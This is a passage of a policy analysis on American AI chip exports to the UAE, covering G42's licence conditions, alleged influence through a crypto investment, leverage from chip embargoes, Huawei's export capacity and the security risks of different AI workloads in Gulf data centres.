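Democrats suspect that the UAE has also bought influence over the president through Sheikh Tahnoon's $500 million investment in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Aryam Investment 1, an Abu Dhabi company that Tahnoon backs, agreed in January 2025 to buy 49 percent of the company. Aryam was to pay half up front, with $187 million going to entities that the Trump family controls, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that IBTimes UK's *'Every President Has Had This Problem'* summarises. At least $31 million was for entities connected to the family of Steve Witkoff, now the US special envoy to the Middle East.

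MGX later used a dollar-pegged World Liberty cryptocurrency to pay for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) reports that a shareholder in the crypto company Circle filed a lawsuit on 22 October 2026, alleging that both deals broke the constitutional ban on certain payments from foreign states to officials. Circle says it has no part in the suit.

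In June 2026 Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee published a report on American decisions that had favoured the UAE after the investment. They counted at least ten, including $1.4 billion in arms sales and the approval of 35,000 chips for G42, according to *Trump family took billions from Arab monarchies* (2026) in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times. But the report did not establish that the decisions were made in exchange for the investment, as IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Defends Sons' Crypto Business* (2026) notes.

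World Liberty's spokesman, David Wachsman, says neither Trump nor Witkoff was involved in the sale and calls claims of a link to chip policy "100% false". The White House says Trump's children manage his assets in a trust. In a CBS interview in November 2026, Trump acknowledged that he was a co-owner but said he knew nothing about the business, which his sons ran. He answered "I don't know" when asked whether foreign investors thought they were buying influence.

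The timing is suspicious, but the US government had other reasons to approve the chips, including Emirati investment and competition with China. G42 also waited ten months after the agreement for its first approval, which covered 35,000 chips, far fewer than the 100,000 a year it had sought. This doesn't rule out improper influence, since G42 might have waited longer without the investment. Messages between the people involved would be better evidence than the dates.

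Democrats may soon be able to demand those messages, because they won both houses of Congress in November and will control them from January 2027. Senator Richard Blumenthal has asked World Liberty for records by 4 January. Elizabeth Warren, who calls the deal corruption, is likely to chair the Banking Committee.

The stake may now do the UAE more harm than good, whatever influence it gave. Democrats have told the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar to expect investigations and warned that any government obstructing them will risk its standing in Washington, according to Washington Post reporting relayed by Tehran Times. The UAE can't regain its old position by withdrawing money it has already paid.

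### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how leverage can shift from a foreign investor to the host country after an investment is made, which he called an obsolescing bargain. Before a foreign company invests in a copper mine, for example, the host needs its money and skills, and the company can still choose another country, so the host offers low taxes. Once the company has dug the mine, it can't move the mine elsewhere. By then the host's officials have seen the profits and learned how the business works. They raise taxes or demand a share of the mine, and the company usually accepts because leaving would cost it even more.

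Abu Dhabi has won such a bargain before. By the end of 1974 it had taken 60 percent of its main oil operations from Western companies, while keeping the companies as minority partners for their expertise.

At Stargate UAE, the Emirati side is paying for the buildings and the power supply, and it probably owns the chips. If OpenAI left, it would lose capacity and time, but the UAE would be stuck with very expensive buildings and fewer tenants to fill them. So the UAE does not gain leverage over the Americans as the buildings go up, the way a host country does with oil fields in Vernon's account. That account fits better where an American company, such as Amazon, has paid for its own servers.

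A data centre also needs new technology from abroad much more often than a mine does. In *Testing the Bargaining Hypothesis in the Manufacturing Sector in Developing Countries*, Stephen Kobrin (1987) tested the theory on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. He concluded that manufacturers did not lose power as inevitably as mining and oil companies did. Where technology kept changing, the foreign company's power faded slowly and could even grow, because the host could learn to run the existing factory but still need the company for the next product.

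AI chips are an extreme case of this. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the performance of leading AI clusters grew about 2.5 times a year between 2019 and 2025. If a host stopped receiving chips, its cluster would fall behind as follows:

share of the leader's performance = 1 ÷ 2.5^years

About half of the growth, measured as a multiple, came from better chips and half from using more of them, at roughly 1.6 times a year each. The host's position therefore looks less bad if we compare its chips with the same number of new ones:

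| Time without new chips | Compared with the leading cluster | Compared with the same number of new chips |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 93% | 96% |
| One year | 40% | 63% |
| Two years | 16% | 39% |
| Three years | 6% | 24% |

A host that wants to train a frontier model should worry that after two years it would have less than a sixth of the leading cluster's computing power. A cloud company that competes on price should worry more that rivals with better chips could do the same work with fewer machines and less electricity.

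A ministry that uses AI to translate documents might not notice any difference, because the old chips that still worked would translate as many pages a day as before. Withholding chips therefore puts strong pressure on the host's ambitions over several years, but very little on its daily business over several weeks. These rates are past averages, and the pressure would be weaker if progress slowed.

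The host can't protect itself well by stockpiling chips. If G42 bought extra chips before its approval ended in April 2027 and stored them for a year, each would then be only 63 percent as fast as a new one.

A chip embargo would hurt the UAE sooner if it came before the campus was full. Epoch AI projects that the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE will hold only about an eighth of the computing power planned for the full gigawatt. If chip deliveries stopped at that point, the UAE would have paid for a lot of land, power and construction with no machines to use them. The United States therefore has particularly strong leverage over the project during the next few years.

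### The fear of a cut-off

The UAE could see a chip embargo coming and would have months or years to adapt, but it would have only hours if Washington ordered OpenAI to stop its services. By then, schools, government offices and the state oil company might be using ChatGPT every day. Even if the UAE thinks such an order very unlikely, it may not want to depend on the judgement of every future American president.

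The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) reported that on 20 November 2026 Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres overseas. He had approved the Abu Dhabi campus himself 18 months earlier. David Bach, the president of the Swiss business school IMD, told the newspaper that American unpredictability was a risk but also an opportunity for the UAE, because companies were looking for more stable places to put their services. The UAE can't easily rely on that argument, since its own data centres depend on American chips.

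Five days before Trump's threat, the UAE joined the United States and other countries in signing the San Francisco Declaration, which commits them to protecting sensitive AI technology together, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). The State Department's announcement, as quoted by the newspaper, contains no American promise to keep supplying the technology to those who protect it.

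The UAE can reduce the damage from a sudden cut-off by keeping some chips under an Emirati operator, with freely available models ready to run on them. The Abu Dhabi company Aleria sells a version of this that lets governments run AI on their own equipment. Its chief executive, Eric Leandri, says this is different from complete technological independence, and Aleria remains committed to Nvidia. Soliman similarly describes sovereignty as a matter of degree, and says the Gulf can increase its own with open models, cheap energy and careful investment.

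### Would G42 have to become American?

G42 is the obvious Emirati operator for such a reserve, but BIS may not want it to remain Emirati. Under the July 2026 rule, G42 and Core42 must apply to keep their approval if they haven't "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027.

Lawyers and analysts have suggested that this could mean several things. G42 could register in an American state, which would be cheap but might change little about who runs it. It could move its headquarters to the United States or sell a majority of its shares to Americans. EnterpriseAM also mentions a compromise in which G42 would put its most sensitive business under American control, with a separate board.

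Elsewhere in the export rules, BIS calls the eight approved American companies "U.S.-headquartered" and traces Chinese companies to the headquarters of their ultimate parent. If it treated G42 the same way, an American registration wouldn't be enough while the parent company remained in Abu Dhabi. But BIS hasn't said it will use this test.

The purpose of the clause is also unclear. EnterpriseAM offers three explanations:

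- The US government wanted to reward the UAE for its help against Iran while keeping a way out, for example if American technology leaked to China.
- It wanted something to trade in later negotiations, perhaps over the $1.4 trillion that the UAE has promised to invest.
- It wanted an American stake in G42, in line with its stake in the chip maker Intel and its "golden share" in US Steel, which carries special rights.

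BIS could have kept a way out or created a bargaining chip with an expiry date alone, without mentioning G42's nationality, so a wish for American ownership best explains the wording. Just Security reports that Emirati officials had promised that G42 would become a US company, "mostly owned by U.S. investors". If so, BIS may have been holding them to that promise.

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين*. On 4 September Bloomberg reported talks about selling a majority stake, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*. Eastmoney's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026) describes the talks as preliminary and adds that G42 was also considering forming a new company in the United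 States. G42 told EnterpriseAM that it already had substantial American ties and declined to comment further on its structure.

Becoming an American company would damage one of G42's main products. G42 sells "sovereign AI" to governments and important industries in the Middle East and Africa. These customers use G42's computers but are supposed to keep the legal and political control they would have if they owned everything themselves. But an American G42 would come under the CLOUD Act, so US authorities could demand its customers' data. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise the core pitch" of this business.

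The promise is already weaker than it sounds. G42 depends on American chips and has Microsoft on its board, and Core42's sites in the United States may give American courts some power over it. But a customer can still choose G42 because it is not an American company. If that changed, it would matter to a foreign ministry worried about American surveillance, though perhaps not to a hospital that mainly wants protection from hackers.

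American ownership of G42 would also let Washington act faster. Washington can now withhold new chips from the company, but that would take a year or more to do harm. If G42 became American, Washington could give it the same orders as OpenAI and Oracle, and Abu Dhabi would lose its best fallback in a sudden cut-off. In return, the UAE would get a more secure supply of chips, which G42's American shareholders would lobby to protect.

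G42 could try to split into an American company that holds the chips and an Emirati one that sells sovereign services. But if BIS regarded the Emirati company as an end user, that company would need its own approval, and the split would not solve the original problem.

Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep G42's approval without restructuring the company. That seems more likely than a full sale, since BIS can extend the approval regardless of G42's nationality. The Trump administration could then still threaten to withhold the approval in the next negotiation, and G42 would still have trouble planning several years ahead.

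### The nuclear agreement and the F-35 sale

The UAE has accepted American conditions on a sensitive technology before. In the civil nuclear agreement the two governments signed in May 2009, it promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory, because both processes can produce material for bombs. If the UAE breaks the promise, the United States can end its cooperation and demand the return of the nuclear material and equipment it has supplied.

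In return, the UAE obtained the right to ask for talks on improving its agreement if the United States offers a more favourable one to another Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons. G42 has no comparable right under the July 2026 rule. If BIS gave Humain better terms, G42 could only ask for the same.

In December 2009, ten days after the agreement took effect, the UAE chose a South Korean group to build four reactors at Barakah. The last entered commercial operation in 2024, and the UAE isn't known to have enriched any uranium. On Vernon's theory, the UAE should have pressed for looser terms once the reactors were running. It apparently had little reason to, because it could buy enriched fuel more cheaply than it could make it. In 2012 it signed contracts with six foreign suppliers, so no single company could easily cut off its fuel.

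A promise not to train powerful models would be harder for the UAE to keep, because the country wants to train them. The UAE also has far fewer than six suppliers of advanced chips. The nuclear agreement is published and provides for inspections by an international agency, whereas much of the AI bargain consists of secret licence conditions and promises that G42 could withdraw.

The UAE's attempt to buy F-35 fighter jets went less well. In November 2020 the State Department notified Congress of a possible sale of up to 50 aircraft for $10.4 billion, and the two governments signed an agreement as Trump's first term ended in January 2021. The Biden administration then reviewed the sale. American officials worried that China might learn the aircraft's secrets, partly because the UAE used Huawei equipment in its mobile networks, and they wanted firm assurances. In December 2021 the UAE suspended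 the talks, citing costs, technical requirements and "sovereign operational restrictions". Earlier that month it had ordered 80 Rafale jets from France.

The United States kept control of its aircraft but didn't get the conditions it wanted, because the UAE could buy another good fighter elsewhere. No other country currently offers chips as good as Nvidia's in large numbers, so the UAE would probably accept tighter conditions on chips than it did on jets. It may still refuse some, such as selling control of G42, which would arguably be a greater loss of sovereignty than limits on how it could fly an aircraft.

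The F-35 case also justifies some of the UAE's worry about a change of government in Washington. One administration signed the sale, and the next reopened it within weeks. A later administration could undo the UAE's new export status just as easily, because BIS granted it through a rule that the agency can change without congressional approval.

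## How does the Gulf compare with the alternatives?

A weak guarantee may still be worth accepting if the alternatives are worse. An American company that needs more compute can build in the United States, in an allied democracy or in the Gulf, where the US government can attach conditions. The government can also block exports of advanced chips to the Gulf. American companies would then put those chips at home or in allied countries, and the Gulf states would turn to other suppliers, mainly Chinese ones. The choice depends on how much speed and electrical power the Gulf adds, and on how much China could supply.

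### Speed and cost

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, compares ten countries as sites for the same 100 MW data centre, including the UAE but not Saudi Arabia. It estimates that getting from project approval to running chips took about 22 months in the UAE before the war with Iran, compared with 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany.

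The researchers then calculated what each site would be worth to its owner. They assumed that the owner rents out Nvidia's GB200 chips for $10 an hour each, finds work for them 70 percent of the time, and replaces them every four years. From this income they subtracted the costs of equipment, construction, power, staff and taxes. They counted twelve years of cash flow plus a final value of eight times the average yearly earnings, and discounted later money by about 6 percent a year. Roughly,

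site value = sum of (each year's cash flow ÷ 1.06^year) + (8 × average yearly earnings ÷ 1.06^12)

An American site would cost about $10 billion. Opening it a year late would add $543 million, more than the $441 million added if electricity prices doubled. Computing equipment makes up most of the cost and its price is similar everywhere, which limits the advantage of cheap Gulf energy.

Most of the penalty for delay seems to come from the discount rate. At a 6 percent rate, if all the money arrives a year later, it loses 5.7 percent of its value (1 − 1/1.06), which is close to the model's result. An AI developer could lose more, because it would also finish its next AI model later.

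Before the war, a UAE site was worth 3.5 percent more than an American one, the best result of the ten. But this lead is fragile. The American projects in the sample took 13 months on average if they had their own gas turbines and 25 if they relied on the grid. The researchers raised these figures to 18 and 30, because they expected longer queues and suspected that the sample favoured fast projects, and then averaged them to get 24 months. Without that adjustment, the average would be 19 months, three months less than the UAE's. The researchers also have only moderate-to-low confidence in their estimates for countries other than the United States.

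Individual projects don't show a clear Emirati advantage either. Epoch AI projects that the first phase of Stargate UAE will open in December 2026, 19 months after the project was announced. OpenAI switched on the first phase of its Stargate site in Texas in 13 months.

The war could erase the UAE's lead, as the researchers' own scenarios suggest:

| Scenario | Assumptions | Value of a UAE site compared with an American one |
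|---|---|---|
| No war | 22 months to connect | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | Six months' delay, 10% higher construction costs excluding computing equipment, insurance at 0.5% of capital cost a year | 1.7% lower |
| Long war | One year's delay, 20% higher construction costs, insurance at 1% | 7.8% lower |

In the long-war scenario, the UAE drops to sixth place. If the war caused only an 18-month delay, the UAE would rank fourth, so insurance and building costs can matter as much as lost time.

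The assumed insurance premium of 0.5 percent, or $150 million a year for Stargate UAE's $30 billion cluster, may be too low. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also cite an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf rose to 5 percent of the amount covered. At that rate, full cover would cost $1.5 billion a year. The owner might insure only part of the cluster, and the rate may have fallen since. However, neither war scenario includes the cost of splitting the campus into several sites or putting data centres underground.

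All three researchers want to keep most AI computing in democracies, and Phillips-Robins advised the Biden administration's commerce secretary, whose department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, from 2023 to 2025. Their model still ranked the UAE first before the war, so it doesn't seem designed to make the Gulf look unattractive.

### Room at home and among allies

American companies can't host all their AI computing in the United States. They have to wait for grid connections and equipment at new sites, and legislators in several states, including Virginia and Georgia, have proposed bills to block new data centres.

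Some allies could take part of the work at little extra cost. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay would make an American site less valuable than sites in Finland, Canada and India. The delay lowers the American site's value by about 5.5 percent, so sites in those three countries are worth at most about 5.5 percent less than an American site built on time. An American company might reasonably pay that much to avoid the risk of Iranian missiles and a host country whose security chief also chairs the company building the site. Persuading it to wait three and a half years for a site in Germany would be harder. Individual projects can also take longer than the average. The American company Colt took six years to open a 100 MW site in Mumbai after buying the land.

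The Gulf is too small to replace either option. According to Epoch AI, AI data centres will probably draw more than 100 GW worldwide by 2030. Drawing 100 GW all year would use 876 terawatt-hours, more than the 800 or so that all the Gulf countries generated for every purpose in 2023. The whole 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi would account for about 5 percent of the projected 100 GW.

However, the UAE can add power quickly. Zanon writes in The National that the state-backed companies Masdar and Ewec have financed a $6.1 billion solar and battery project to supply 1 GW around the clock from 2027. That is about as much as Stargate UAE would need, so the Gulf could provide useful extra capacity while American sites wait for power.

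### What China could deliver

In 2026, Huawei, China's strongest competitor to Nvidia, could not have replaced American chips in the Gulf at close to the planned scale. This weakens an argument that supporters of Gulf hosting often make, that if the United States refuses to sell chips there, China will sell its own, and the United States will lose influence without keeping AI out of the region.

In July 2025 Huawei was offering potential customers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia low thousands of its older Ascend 910B chips, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). The two countries had recently made deals for well over a million American chips over several years. More than a year later, Huawei had still not won over customers in the Gulf, according to Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026), a Portuguese summary of Bloomberg reporting.

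Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, also told reporters on 17 September 2026 that the company couldn't meet demand even in China and had no plans for a full international expansion, as Pan, Hall and colleagues reported in *Huawei fordert Nvidia mit neuen KI-Chips heraus* (2026). It does send limited quantities to some countries where demand is especially strong, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*. Huawei had recently raised the price of its newer Ascend 950DT chip by 60 percent, blaming a shortage of components, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*.

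Huawei's chips are also much slower. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* lists the 950DT at 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and Nvidia's B300, the AI chip in GB300 servers, at 10^16. The Nvidia figure probably includes the speed gained by skipping zeros, and would be about half as high without it. Matching one B300 would therefore take five to ten Huawei chips, and matching the 35,000 chips approved for G42 would take 175,000 to 350,000. By comparison, the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

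The gap is smaller for inference, which often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. Huawei's 950DT reads its memory half as fast as Nvidia's B300, so two 950DTs might replace one B300 for some of this work. Even then, G42 would need about 70,000 of them, far more than Huawei has offered anyone abroad.

Huawei's bid in Egypt gives the best indication of what it could export. Huawei offered the Egyptian government 2,008 Ascend chips, and the US State Department began assembling a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, as Stan reported in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (2026). In raw speed, the Ascend chips would equal at most 400 B300s, or about six servers. Pixel Magazine suggests the sale would matter mainly as a precedent, since it would be the first confirmed export of Ascend chips for AI data centres.

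Huawei has failed to sell its chips in the Gulf, but customers there were expecting American chips at the time and might accept Huawei's if they had no others. The Chinese government also backs technology exports, and might press Huawei to favour a Gulf customer over a Chinese one. But even 10,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips would provide only 3 to 6 percent of the raw speed of G42's 35,000 American chips. Huawei plans to release a new generation every year, but the chip scheduled for 2029 should be less than half as fast on 8-bit numbers as the one Nvidia planned to release in late 2026.

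China offers the Gulf data centres and AI models as well as chips. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent already have data centres in the region, and Chinese developers publish powerful, cheap models that anyone can use, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026). Selling American chips to the Gulf doesn't keep these models out, because a Gulf company can run a Chinese model on an Nvidia server.

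Refusal would therefore have greatly affected training in the Gulf, probably for several years, and everyday AI services less so. Emirati investors could still have paid for data centres abroad and used them remotely. The UAE and France, for example, are already pursuing a joint project worth more than $30 billion.

### Who wants the Gulf sites, and why

The Trump administration wants other countries to build on American technology. Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, as saying that the United States had a duty to promote its technological leadership as well as protect it. The administration also wants the investment that the UAE has promised, and the president's family has business ties there. The argument for spreading American technology supports selling chips but not removing the conditions, since Washington was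 already selling chips to G42 with conditions before July 2026.

American companies mainly want power and customers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company's biggest problem was a shortage of power, not a surplus of compute. This shortage is a strong reason to build wherever electricity is available soonest. But the companies keep the profits from a Gulf site while sharing the security risks with everyone else. If someone stole a powerful model and used it to attack hospitals, for example, the developer would bear only part of the harm.

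Emirati officials present their country as a careful partner. According to Just Security, the minister of state for AI has described the building programme as a measured expansion that won't run "blindly" ahead of demand. The UAE gains from this image, but it has some basis, because G42 did remove a lot of Chinese equipment. However, outsiders can't check many of the current safeguards, and some are voluntary.

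Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argued in January 2026 that the United States and China were in a "compute marathon", in which the side with more compute would lead. He wanted American companies to use the Gulf to serve customers in Asia and Africa, and thought that clear standards would encourage other countries to choose American technology over Chinese. The institute has received funding from the Emirati government.

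Extra compute helps, as Soliman argues, but a chip adds the same amount in Texas as in Abu Dhabi. Hosting chips in the Gulf therefore increases total American compute only if they would otherwise have to wait for power. It also matters who would control the chips in a crisis.

Hussain, writing for the New Lines Institute, wanted Washington to limit its restrictions on chips for the UAE in return for location trackers and reports on each shipment. The United States would benefit from Emirati investment in American data centres, including about $7 billion that MGX planned to put into Stargate. Hussain overstates the Emirati project, however, by crediting it with the $500 billion planned for Stargate in the United States. The trade would have given both sides something they wanted, but it has been harder to make since July 2026 because G42 can receive chips without a licence until its approval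 expires.

### Who wants stricter terms

The main critics don't want to refuse the Gulf altogether. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wanted the United States to continue its partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia but keep the most advanced training at home and in its closest allies, such as Britain and Australia. Other partners would get enough compute for less advanced work. She wrote in July 2025, a year before BIS eased its rules. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on the dangers of AI, supported her report.

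Egan's limit would be difficult to maintain. Egan cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, in two years a cluster with one-eighth of the compute that trained today's best model could train an equally capable one in the same time. The limit would keep the Gulf behind the United States, but it wouldn't permanently keep any particular ability out of the Gulf.

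A Just Security article criticized the July 2026 rule for giving up US control over compute without obtaining any visible new security commitments. The article shares two authors with the Carnegie model, so its figures on speed and cost are not independent evidence. The objection has been somewhat weaker since November, when BIS restricted large rentals to Chinese companies. BIS could also still let G42's approval expire. But the November rule doesn't require anyone to protect model weights, so that part of the criticism still stands.

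Members of Congress have repeated warnings from American intelligence agencies about the UAE's relationship with China. Democrats have a political interest in attacking a deal connected to the president's family, but some Republicans also want tighter control, including Senator Tom Cotton, who introduced the bill to require location checks. A law would be harder for the next administration to reverse than a BIS rule. It would also be harder to correct, so Congress would have to avoid setting a limit on chips or training that would soon become outdated.

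Phillips-Robins and colleagues would keep working with the Gulf but avoid depending on it. They worry about its links with China, its governments' interest in surveillance, and the risk of war. Their preferred coalition of democracies would spread these risks, but it needs countries such as Germany and South Korea to build much faster. Until they do, American companies will have a commercial reason to build elsewhere.

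### What each kind of work exposes

The case for the Gulf also depends on what the machines there will do:

| Work in the Gulf | What could go wrong if the guarantees fail | Could it go elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Inference with older models | Someone copies users' data or weights that newer models have overtaken | Only if local law lets the data leave |
| Inference with the newest models | Someone copies users' data or the company's most valuable weights | Usually, with slightly slower replies |
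| Training by an American company | Someone copies new weights, code and research methods, or an attack stops the run | Yes, wherever there is enough power |
| Training by a local company | The company builds a model for a purpose or customer that Washington opposes | Partly, by renting chips abroad |

Running older models for local users is the easiest work to justify. Ministries and hospitals may have to keep their data in the country, so a data centre in Texas can't always replace one in Abu Dhabi. Older models' weights are also worth less to a thief. Suppose a training run kept 35,000 chips busy for 165 days. If the compute needed halves every eight months, training an equally capable model on the same chips 16 months later would take 41 days. A capable developer would then save much less time by stealing the old model. But even an old model can help someone write malicious software,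 and a thief could remove its safeguards.

Theft of the newest models is more dangerous because it would give the thief abilities that nobody can yet reproduce cheaply. Running them in the Gulf also brings less benefit, since few users would notice slightly slower replies from a distant data centre. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect delays to matter more for robots, self-driving cars and live translation. For now, the best reasons to run the newest models in the Gulf are data laws and a shortage of power elsewhere.

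An American company that trains its most advanced models in the Gulf also exposes its code and research methods, and an attack could interrupt months of work. The main benefit is earlier access to power. Before the war, that advantage was two months, which hardly seems enough to justify these risks, especially when sites in Texas have opened faster. The company could still do less sensitive work in the Gulf, such as using an older model to sort training data.

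Training by a local company exposes few American secrets, so encrypting OpenAI's weights doesn't make that training safer. The US government would worry more about the finished model, which might help an Emirati surveillance agency or end up with a Chinese partner. The risk may be limited for now, because G42 has less talent and capacity than the largest American cloud companies, and most new Gulf deals apply existing AI to fields such as banking and industry. But refusing to sell chips would restrict local training more than other work, since Huawei can't supply enough of its own chips. Washington could target local training more narrowly by approving some chips only for inference.
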